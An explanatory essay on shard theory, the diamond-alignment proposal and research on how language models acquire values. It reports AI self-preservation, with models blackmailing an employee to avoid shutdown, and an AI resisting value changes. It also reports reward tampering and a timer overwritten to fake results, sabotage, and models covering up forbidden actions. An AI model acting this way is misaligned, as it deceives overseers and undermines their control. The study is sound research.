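Turner revised part of his argument in a 2025 follow-up. In 2022 he assumed that a system would have no concept of reward early in training, much as a baby knows about juice before it knows about reward. But a language model has already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously. As evidence he cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually trained a model towards tampering with its own reward function, and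 the model tampered with it in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

AI systems often find unintended ways to score well, for example by writing a program that contains the answers to the tests it has to pass. Turner considers this a different problem, because the system exploits a badly specified task without tampering with the reward signal. The distinction is not always clear. A reader of the LessWrong version of the follow-up described an AI that was told to speed up a calculation and overwrote the timer to show zero.

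Turner has at least said what would prove him wrong. Ordinary training would have to produce a system that tries to influence the reward signal and that, across varied tasks, chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward more than 70% of the time. Shard theory made no prediction this definite about people.

### The proposal, step by step

In October 2022, Turner applied these ideas in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, which aims for an AI system that makes a great many diamonds. He chose diamonds because they are much simpler than human values but are still things in the world that a system might or might not care about. In the story, the system also kills everyone, which Turner allows because he is asking only whether developers can instil a value they have chosen.

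1. Developers train a large network to predict images, text and other data, with more about diamonds than usual. It then learns to imitate people, some of whom are walking towards diamonds because they want them.
2. They put the network in control of a robot and reward it for approaching diamonds.
3. They replace the diamond with other objects and penalise the robot for approaching those.
4. They set harder and harder tasks, from mazes to simulated games of chess. Each ends with a diamond and a reward.
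5. They offer gambles, such as two diamonds for certain or a 50% chance of five, and reward the system for taking the gamble, which is worth 2.5 diamonds on average.
6. The system becomes able to understand its own training, and avoids changes that would make it care less about diamonds.
7. Its shards settle their differences and merge into one stable set of preferences.

In Turner's account, the order of training matters because the network has a concept of a diamond before it receives any reward. The easiest change for training to make is then to connect that concept to the existing routine for walking towards something. The developers never have to define how pure a diamond must be. The system moves towards whatever most resembles a typical diamond, and later uses the same concept to make plans.

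A clever system might look for something that activates its concept of a diamond more strongly than any diamond does. Turner answers that a man who values his friends doesn't want to find the daydream that would best convince him he was with them, because he can foresee that he would be sitting alone.

### Diamonds, or something that goes with them?

Nate Soares replied in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*. His organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had posed the original problem of building a diamond maximizer. He expected the system to learn subgoals about glittering things, stones cut in certain styles, or being close to a diamond.

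The third step is supposed to prevent this. The table uses objects that Turner suggests, with made-up scores. Each object appears equally often, and the robot gets 1 for approaching the diamond and −1 for approaching anything else.

| What the robot has learned to approach | Diamond | Sapphire | Five chairs | White shiny object | Other small object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any object | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
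| Gems | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| White shiny things | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Diamonds | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Diamonds that a trainer has put out | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Whatever brings reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The swaps eliminate the first three rules, but the last three earn the same score under any reward in this set-up. The trainers can add more swaps, but only for the differences they think of. For the rest, Turner relies on the network's existing concepts. He expects training to strengthen whichever concept is most active, and suggests putting the label "diamond" under the diamond to activate the right one. Developers could also look inside the network and adjust the scenes until only its internal signal for a diamond distinguishes the rewarded cases.

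His 2025 correction makes the last row harder to dismiss, because the diamond system is also pretrained on a large dataset and may also have learned about reward before the robot starts to act.

Turner agreed that the diamond shard might fail to form properly, and called this one of the main ways the plan could go wrong. But he asked why Soares expected subgoals about glitter to appear instead of one about diamonds, rather than alongside it. The maze network is some evidence for both views, since it learned to seek the cheese but also kept a habit of heading for the corner. In the proposal, a few other shards do no harm as long as the diamond shard is the strongest. Turner expects the system to acquire weaker ones for reward, games and human approval.

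Soares also doubted that training would produce intelligence at all, since a robot that only walks towards diamonds never learns to think. If developers reward it in settings where it has to think, they will also strengthen goals such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner replied that his fourth step requires plenty of thinking, and that diamonds come up in every task, whereas a maze shard is useful only in mazes. His reply works for goals like solving mazes, but not for goals that help with every task. Turner's own story includes a shard for seeking power, which grows because power is so widely useful, and curiosity could grow in the same way.

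### Would the value survive self-reflection?

In the later steps, the system can examine itself. Turner expects this ability to develop because it improves prediction. If a man eats pretzels only when he sees them and doesn't know this about himself, he will wrongly predict that he'll walk past a bag on his way out. Likewise, a system that keeps predicting what it will see next has to learn which of its shards control its behavior in which situations, and eventually how training changes them.

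If diamonds still dominate the AI's decisions at that point, it will reject any change that would make it care less about them, because fewer diamonds would result. It would also be better able than a person to protect its values, because it could test an update on a copy of itself or restore an earlier version if its values had begun to drift.

Some of its shards would still conflict. One might make it visit a nearby diamond and miss a brief chance to acquire 100 others. Getting the 100 first and visiting the nearby one afterwards would satisfy both shards, so both favour changing the system to act that way. Turner calls the overall settlement among the shards a values handshake.

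Soares doubted that the value placed on diamonds would prevail, because the result depends heavily on how a mind resolves conflicts among its values. Most people could not kill a hundred thousand others one by one, but some could drop a nuclear bomb that would kill as many. Someone who notices this inconsistency might decide to care more about distant people, or less about those nearby. A person might also enjoy mocking a rival group while feeling slightly uneasy about it, and the enjoyment may not survive reflection even though it is the stronger feeling.

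Turner replied that the second case arises because the enjoyment conflicts directly with other values, such as kindness, that play a larger part in reflection. Shards for diamonds and staples would conflict only over resources, which could be divided between them. He still took Soares's worry seriously, and said he would like a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions.

One commenter thought the shards closest to planning and self-examination, such as those for doing science or gaining power, would win. People have an urge to eat ice cream when they see it, but few conclude on reflection that eating it is a moral good, and they plan around the urge. The AI might likewise plan around a shard that began as "if there is a diamond, approach it". Another reader proposed treating reflection as one more context for training, and rewarding the system when it concludes that it wants more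 diamonds. This would work only if the trainers could tell whether the conclusion was sincere. A third reader, who wanted to train a million variants and learn from the results, recognized that the variants that looked best might only be better at deceiving the trainers.

A further limitation of Turner's argument about self-protection is that it applies to whatever value is dominant when the system learns to protect its values. If that value is power or glitter, the same reasoning implies that the system will protect it.

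### Who chooses the details?

Charlie Steiner discusses the timing in *Shard theory alignment requires magic* (2023), which considers a similar plan for human values. He uses "magic" to mean steps that people need to remind themselves they don't know how to do. A system that begins to protect its values too early will preserve simple goals that nobody wanted, while one that begins too late may already have learned to exploit flaws in the reward. Nobody knows how to recognize the right moment or how to bring it about.

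Developers also have to choose the tasks and rewards. If the environment is too simple, the system can succeed without any concept that refers to people. If it is too hard, the system can learn the wrong lesson. In Steiner's example, a beginner plays chess only against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, and gets a reward for each piece captured. The beginner learns to trade pieces but never learns to win. With human values, developers must also decide whether to reward kindness to individuals or to groups, over what length of time, and which answers to moral dilemmas are right, and each choice could produce different shards.

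Turner disliked the title and said he had already described many of these problems as open research questions. He added that value formation might be so robust that most reasonable choices would work, even if nobody could yet justify confidence in it. Steiner accepted that this was possible but asked how anyone would find out. A process is robust only to some range of choices, and people who think about the problem in the wrong terms may make choices outside that range.

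Another reader, who supports the approach, thought that almost any set of values friendly to humans would be enough to prevent extinction, and that developers could correct the details later. That is plausible only if the system still lets them correct it, but in the diamond story, the plan succeeds because the system can resist changes to its values.

### A child and a machine

Byrnes gives several reasons to doubt that training an AI system is much like raising a child. The most important is that a loving upbringing may work partly because the child's inborn social drives respond to it. A system without such drives might understand people very well and still not care about them, like the high-functioning sociopaths he describes. Developers would have to write equivalent drives into the reward.

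Developers have some advantages over parents. They choose the entire reward function, so they can leave out the rewards that people get from bullying or revenge. They can also inspect, to some extent, what the network is computing.

Byrnes thinks people soon lose a desire that no longer leads to reward. If so, human values may look stable partly because people keep getting the same rewards. Turner's system has to take control of its own training to keep valuing diamonds, and no person has done anything like that.

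A separate objection is that people behave well because they live among equals. One commenter on Soares's reply argued that evolution trained humans to appear trustworthy to those they were likely to need, not to care about others as such. A person who cheats his neighbours will meet them again, and they can combine against him. An AI system more powerful than everyone else would have no such reason to cooperate. Voudouris and colleagues likewise observe that social norms and institutions do not yet constrain AI systems as they do people. *Alignment is social*, a 2025 talk at a machine learning conference, describes the main alignment problem of any society as getting self-interested people to act in ways that are good for others. It proposes a social solution that doesn't depend on giving everyone the same preferences.

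In reply, another commenter accepted that morality developed when individuals had little power, but argued that moral concern can still come to dominate a society, because people who share a cause act together when selfish people stay at home. The same might be true of AI systems, though the motive that united them might not be kind. People also care about babies and dogs, which can't punish anyone for neglect. But humans have much more power over farm animals than over one another, and most people don't treat pigs as well as dogs.

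### Evolution as a warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, and Soares draw a different lesson from human history in "You Don't Get What You Train For", the fourth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, and a taste for sugar helped them get enough energy. Their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy, and contraception, which separates sex from having children. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to end up with preferences just as far from what their developers trained them for. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, biologists can't read a person's behaviour from a string of DNA, and engineers know even less about how a model's weights determine what it will do. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that people would tend to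 die as a side effect of such a system using the world's resources for its own ends, even if it hated no one.

Turner had used the same fact about evolution to show that a process can select for something without producing creatures that want it, so selecting for reward need not produce reward-seekers. His point is compatible with the book's, because if training doesn't reliably instil a desire for reward, it may not reliably instil a desire for what the developers intended either.

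Pope thinks evolution is the wrong comparison. His *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) mainly addresses the idea that an AI system's abilities will suddenly leap ahead while its alignment fails to keep up. People who expect this often point to humans, whose technology took off in a tiny fraction of evolutionary time. Pope explains the take-off by the difference in speed between learning within a lifetime and evolution. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one change to the genome. For most of history, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Once humans could pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they learned through culture, knowledge accumulated about 100,000 times faster than through genes.

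AI developers do not train a system for billions of steps, delete it, and then make one small adjustment to the next. Pope concludes that they therefore cannot make a sudden gain by starting to keep learning that was previously lost. He still thinks rapid progress is possible, for instance if AI systems do most AI research, but he expects alignment methods to keep working on the more capable systems.

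He makes a similar argument about values. Evolution could shape people's brains only through the genome, and it could not reward anyone for wanting descendants, because early humans had no concept of genetic fitness. Each modern person is also a new training run, with modern rewards from the start, rather than an ancient human moved to a new environment. In *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, also from 2023, Pope adds that evolution could not penalise a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed, whereas developers can penalise an AI system when they see it do something they dislike. He put the chance of catastrophe at around 5%.

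The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Response to Quintin Pope's evolution provides no evidence* that explaining one event is no reason to stop citing evolution altogether, since the same standard would rule out almost every historical comparison. Pope replied that two situations can look alike but have completely different causes, in which case one is not evidence about the other. Pope is persuasive about the speed of human progress, but his argument about values is less complete. Developers can penalise only what they notice, and a capable system may meet its equivalent of ice cream after they have stopped monitoring it.

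The book's own examples are also open to dispute. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a semi-outsider review, points out that too much sugar harms health and fertility, so sucralose may bring people closer to what evolution favours. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that intelligence has made humans an enormous success by evolution's own measure. Whether humans have failed by that measure depends on when one counts, however. A commenter on Soares's reply notes that richer and more educated people tend to have fewer children, and that any birth rate below replacement eventually leads to no descendants. If women had 1.5 children each and replacement required 2.1, each generation would be 71% the size of the last, and the tenth would be about 3% of the original.

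*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the book, compares AI training to dog breeding. Like AI developers, breeders choose the environment and the traits they want, and most breeds seldom attack people unprovoked. According to the essay, training should work better than breeding because it adjusts every weight directly instead of waiting for useful mutations, and because a language model can represent an idea such as human welfare, which a dog's genes cannot. But a model could understand the idea without being motivated by it. The essay also describes a scenario in which dogs become far more intelligent than people and still love being cared for, but might decide to replace their owners with better ones.

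## Language models: values learned from text and training

Turner's plan for the diamond robot starts by training a network to predict data and adds rewards later. Developers train language models in the same order. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of human writing. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it to predict good replies in sample conversations, then to make the better of two replies more likely than the worse one. They may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for the replies it writes or the tasks it completes and is the only one of these methods that closely resembles the juice story.

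In shard theory, a baby starts with almost no preferences and almost no world model, and the two develop together. A language model, by contrast, can already write about juice, friendship, jealousy and reward by the time it gets its first reward. Training with rewards may still strengthen whichever computations were active, as shard theory assumes, but the model learned those computations by predicting text written by people who already had values.

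*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this with a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story well, a model has to represent what each of them knows and wants. Prediction does not by itself give the model preferences, but a model predicting what an ambitious character would write produces the same words as an ambitious writer would. If it can send emails or run programs, it also produces the same actions.

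### What text about AI does to a model

Much of what people have written about AI describes it lying, seizing power or refusing to be switched off. A model that learns from this text how AIs behave might behave that way itself, which Turner has called self-fulfilling misalignment. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by comparing four models with 6.9 billion weights each. All four learned from about 550 billion words and word fragments, and only the material about AI differed. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

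The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios based on articles | Scenarios based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
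| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

For each article scenario, thousands of the extra documents described similar situations, so the results in that column could partly reflect familiarity with the answers. The textbook scenarios are a better test because the researchers wrote no documents for them. The documents about aligned AI had a large effect there too, but those about misaligned AI had no effect.

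Adding good examples also worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues note that many of the added documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it. The model trained on filtered text had almost no examples of an AI in such a situation.

All four models then went through the same post-training. When the researchers also instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with the aligned documents. Surprisingly, the model with the misaligned documents chose the misaligned action less often than the one with ordinary text, possibly because post-training can more easily correct a behaviour the model already represents clearly.

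The documents also worked when they were added only in the last 1% of training before post-training, which took about a tenth as much artificial text. The final rate without the instruction was then 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when the documents were present throughout.

These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and the researchers trained each version only once. They also measured choices between two written options, not behavior on a long task, and their post-training did not include the kind of reinforcement learning that leading developers now use. The experiment is still good evidence that text can affect a model's later choices without anyone rewarding those choices. The rule in the juice example doesn't cover this effect, which is closer to the suggestion that children learn many of their values through language.

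Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Berglund and colleagues that shows the same thing with a simpler behaviour. Berglund's team trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although they had never trained it on an example of this.

Text can also change what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained models on documents discussing the principles an assistant should follow, and then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on different documents could end up with different values even if the examples were identical. Suppose both learn to refuse to give out a customer's address. A model whose documents presented this as respect for privacy might also refuse when its own company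 asks, while one whose documents presented it as following company policy might comply. Pope and Turner would expect something like this, since they think the effect of a reward depends on which concepts are active when it arrives.

### Do a model's values depend on context?

Shard theory implies that training strengthens a value mainly in situations like those in which the rewards were received. Several studies of language models are relevant to this claim, but the researchers did not set out to test shard theory, so relating their results to it is a matter of interpretation.

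In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied hundreds of thousands of real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They defined a value as any consideration about what is good or right, such as human wellbeing or factual accuracy, that appeared to influence Claude's reply to a subjective question. This definition is nearly as broad as shard theory's. They found more than 3,000 values, and VentureBeat reported that Claude adapted its values to different contexts, from relationship advice to historical analysis.

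That fits shard theory, but it would also be true of someone with one fixed set of priorities. A doctor might talk about kindness with a grieving family and about accuracy with a laboratory, while caring about both in each conversation. Better evidence for shard theory would be a model that weighs the same two values differently when the context changes in a way that shouldn't matter.

Anthropic's follow-up, *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026), came somewhat closer. It reduced the thousands of values to four scales, one of which runs from emotional warmth to rigour, and applied them to 309,815 conversations with three Claude models in 20 languages. According to The Decoder, the study found systematic differences between models and between languages. If the same model weighs warmth against rigour differently in Hindi and in French, its values depend on something other than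 the problem at hand. But people who write in different languages may bring different problems, so this is hard to test with real conversations.

In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested models from four developers on more than 300,000 requests in which two principles conflict. The models prioritized the principles differently. The researchers also found thousands of contradictions or ambiguities in the written guidelines for such models, so some of the inconsistency may come from the guidelines themselves.

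### Lessons that stay narrow and lessons that spread

The most detailed evidence about context comes from attempts to stop Claude from blackmailing people. In one fictional test, Claude manages a company's email and learns that an employee called Kyle is about to shut Claude down and is having an affair. Earlier versions of Claude often threatened to reveal the affair.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this mainly to gaps in post-training. Nearly all of Claude's training in harmless behaviour used ordinary conversations, without tools such as email. This was enough for a chatbot, but the good behaviour did not carry over reliably to a model that could use tools. Adding tool descriptions to the training conversations sped up the model's improvement on the tests, even though it never needed the tools. Shard theory can explain this result, because the tool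 descriptions are part of the context in which training strengthens the behaviour.

The researchers then tried to remove the problem through training. They measured how often an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in three tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount of text (words and fragments) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
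| None | – | 22% |
| Refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with replies that discuss the ethics of the choice | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of these replies | 85 million | 1% |
| Advising people who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right action had surprisingly little effect, even when the situations were very similar to the tests. Training on replies that gave good reasons worked far better. But training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader set of audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods.

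The advice in the last row did carry over to the tests. In those conversations, a person has the dilemma and Claude only helps them think it through, whereas in the tests Claude must decide what to do itself. A theory of habits tied to similar situations would not predict such a strong effect from the advice. Pope and Turner can answer that shards use concepts, and that a model reasoning about honesty activates the same concept in both cases. They would then have to explain why the refusals, which are also about honesty, carried over so much less.

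The contrast is not always so clear. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that used reinforcement learning to encourage traits such as truthfulness. In one small model, the improvement spread to other subjects and to separate tests of alignment. In other models the effect was much weaker, perhaps because the training examples were not good enough or the models had less room to improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

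### Preferences on a single scale

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, reports that language models' choices are mostly consistent with each other, which might not be the case if a model's values were a loose collection of influences. It tests this by asking models to choose between outcomes in many different scenarios and checking whether a single utility function fits all the answers. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and an agent that follows it always prefers the outcome with the higher number. So if a model that follows one prefers A to B and B to C, it must also prefer A to C.

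A stricter requirement is that choices between gambles follow expected utility. Suppose that, for some model, curing a patient has a utility of 10, planting a wood has a utility of 4, and doing nothing has a utility of 0. A 50% chance of curing the patient is then worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the model should choose it over planting the wood. A model whose choice changes with the wording of the question, or with which option is in view, does not have stable utilities.

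*Utility Engineering* reports that the choices of more capable models fit a utility function more closely. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models develop their own value systems, and that correcting their outward behaviour may not be enough as they become more autonomous.

This counts against the idea that a language model is only a bundle of unrelated habits, but less clearly against shard theory. Overall consistency can hide the effects of context, as it could with Brown and Young's maze agents. Short questions about abstract outcomes leave out most of the circumstances that might activate different shards, such as a long task, an impatient user or a threat of shutdown. For example, a model could rank honesty above winning in every questionnaire and still cheat after repeatedly failing to write a working program.

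Shard theory also allows for growing coherence, since Turner expects the shards of a capable system to reach a values handshake. The result therefore fits the theory, but inconsistent preferences would have fitted it too, as the behavior of a simple system. For such results to test the theory, Pope and Turner would need to say in advance how capable a model must be before its preferences should become coherent.

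Larger models may also be better at portraying one consistent character. Their coherence would then come from the text and not from a settlement among shards.

### A small amount of bad code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write code with security flaws that the models didn't disclose to the user. The models also began to say, in conversations unrelated to code, that they wanted to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

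*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises the work that followed. Training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports has the same effect in several families of models. The models can still refuse openly harmful requests, so they have not just lost their safeguards. Even a tiny addition to the network that shifts its activity in only one direction can produce the change.

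The juice rule suggests that training on insecure code would have a much narrower effect, strengthening the habits that produce insecure code, mostly in conversations about programming. To explain the change in other conversations, a shard theorist would have to assume that the training strengthened something more general that was already active.

There is good evidence for that assumption. Marks and colleagues describe research by Wang and colleagues on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that training had made misaligned. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that they call a "toxic persona". They could increase or reduce the misaligned behaviour by amplifying or suppressing this pattern. In ordinary text, the same pattern was active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

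This pattern resembles a shard, since certain contexts activate it and it influences what the model does. But Pope and Turner define a shard by the past rewards that produced it, and this pattern seems to have formed during pretraining, when the model learned to predict people who behave badly. If it counts as a shard, the theory has to include influences learned through prediction.

Misalignment from narrow training also spreads unevenly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could help predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. They also varied the training schedule to look for a version that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned in general, and found no strong example. The broad change therefore seems easier for the network to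 learn than a narrow one, and what the network learned earlier affects where the broad change appears.

### Does training select a character?

Marks, Lindsey and Olah propose a rival explanation for these results. In their view, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. A person who secretly puts security flaws into someone else's program is more likely than most to be malicious, so a model trained on such programs comes to portray a more malicious Assistant.

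We can illustrate this with made-up numbers. Suppose the Assistant could be only one of two characters, and the model starts out 99% certain that it is the conscientious one. A conscientious programmer would write a given piece of insecure code by mistake 2% of the time, while a malicious one would write it 80% of the time. After one example, the probability that the Assistant is malicious is:

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 29%

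| Examples of insecure code | Probability of malice if nobody asked for the flaws | Probability of malice if the user asked for them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 29% | 1% |
| 2 | 94% | 1% |

The last column assumes that both characters would write insecure code equally often when a user asks for it, perhaps for a lesson on computer security. The examples then provide no evidence of malice. Researchers have found that if they change the training data so that the user explicitly asks for insecure code, the model learns to write it but does not become broadly misaligned. Training adjusts weights and does not carry out this calculation, but the result can be similar.

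The juice rule doesn't explain this experiment as well, because the model produces almost the same code in both cases and training strengthens it equally. A shard theorist can reply that the request changes the context, so different computations are active. That is reasonable, but it doesn't predict which ones. The character account does, because it is based on what sort of person would write such code in each situation.

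It may also explain why refusals taught Claude so little. A character might turn down an opportunity for blackmail because blackmail is wrong, because it expects to get caught, or because it did not notice the opportunity. A reply that explains the ethics of the choice rules out most of these reasons. This is an interpretation, but Kutasov and colleagues did hope to give the model a clearer picture of Claude's character. They found that training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AI systems cut one model's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though few, if any, of the stories were about blackmail.

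Kutasov and colleagues also found in one of their tests that Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage research when the AI in the story had a different name. They think the model then treats the situation as the start of a dramatic story and relies on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs in such stories behave. A shard theorist could equally treat the name as a cue that activates certain values. But no human child's conscience depends this much on being called by the right name, so the result suggests that a model's values are attached to a character.

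The Assistant sometimes shows traits that nobody would have rewarded, which is further evidence that its traits come from text. When researchers made Claude Opus 4 begin its reasoning with a reference to its secret goal, it wrote that the goal was making paperclips, as in a well-known story about AI takeover. Models also refer to "our ancestors" when asked why humans like sugar. Lu and colleagues compared models before and after post-training and found that the internal direction that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters existed before post-training, when it seemed to represent helpful, professional people.

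Marks and colleagues contrast this with an Assistant that a model would have "learned from scratch" in post-training. The phrase means something different here than in Byrnes's work, because the network still started with random weights. In Marks and colleagues' account, a pretrained model has already learned many characters from text, and post-training selects among them, whereas the baby in the juice story has no characters to select from.

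The two accounts can both be partly right. A character could consist of many context-dependent influences that usually occur together in text, and training could strengthen some of them without strengthening the others. In that case, selection would explain why honesty and kindness tend to change together, and shards would explain why some lessons stay narrow. The accounts differ most over traits that are related only because the same people tend to have them. Researchers who trained a model to use old-fashioned names for birds found that it began to say the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 19th century. Someone could have predicted this by asking what sort of person uses those names, but not by looking at past rewards.

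Jan Betley's *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (2026) has since proposed a vocabulary much closer to shard theory. It suggests describing models by the computations that influence their actions, each of which can respond to particular contexts and gain or lose influence in training. The definition Betley quotes takes its example, the rubbish-collecting robot, from Turner's essay on reward. Betley argues that such terms might be more useful than the present ones because they correspond better to how training changes a model. His proposal does not mean that emergent misalignment confirms shard theory.

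### Are language models the relevant case?

Byrnes accepts much of the character account, and Marks and colleagues list him among the people who had already discussed the idea. But he expects the most powerful future AI to work more like a brain, with a reward function that programmers write explicitly and a value function that keeps learning from it. He thinks the good behaviour of language models is little evidence of what such a system would want.

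Byrnes's reason is that a language model turns predictions directly into behaviour. If people in its training text usually thank each other, it predicts thanks and therefore writes thanks. A woman, by contrast, can predict that her colleague will start shouting without shouting herself. Whether she imitates the colleague depends on whether she finds the idea rewarding, which in Byrnes's account depends on her inborn social drives. A brain-like AI would likewise get its motives from its reward function, and experiments on pretraining text would not help developers write a better one.

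Other researchers think current models are the ones that matter, partly because they already act in the world. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Developers have to understand why, even if future systems are designed differently. The leading systems of 2026 are also still language models with extensive further training, and nobody has built the brain-like system that Byrnes has in mind.

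In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub) says he thinks most current models are fairly well aligned. If he had to choose between the values that Claude 3 Opus would reach on reflection and those of a typical human, he would probably choose Claude's. Someone who holds that training must produce alien goals has to explain how it produced these models. But Hubinger remains very worried about later systems and does not treat the success of present methods as a guarantee that they will keep working.

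The disagreement partly depends on how much reinforcement learning future models receive. Anthropic acknowledges that post-training might give models goals beyond those of the character they portray, and that making it longer and more intensive could make models less like characters. Such models would be closer to the case Byrnes worries about, even if their training began with human text. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning and even grew, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. The researchers do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.
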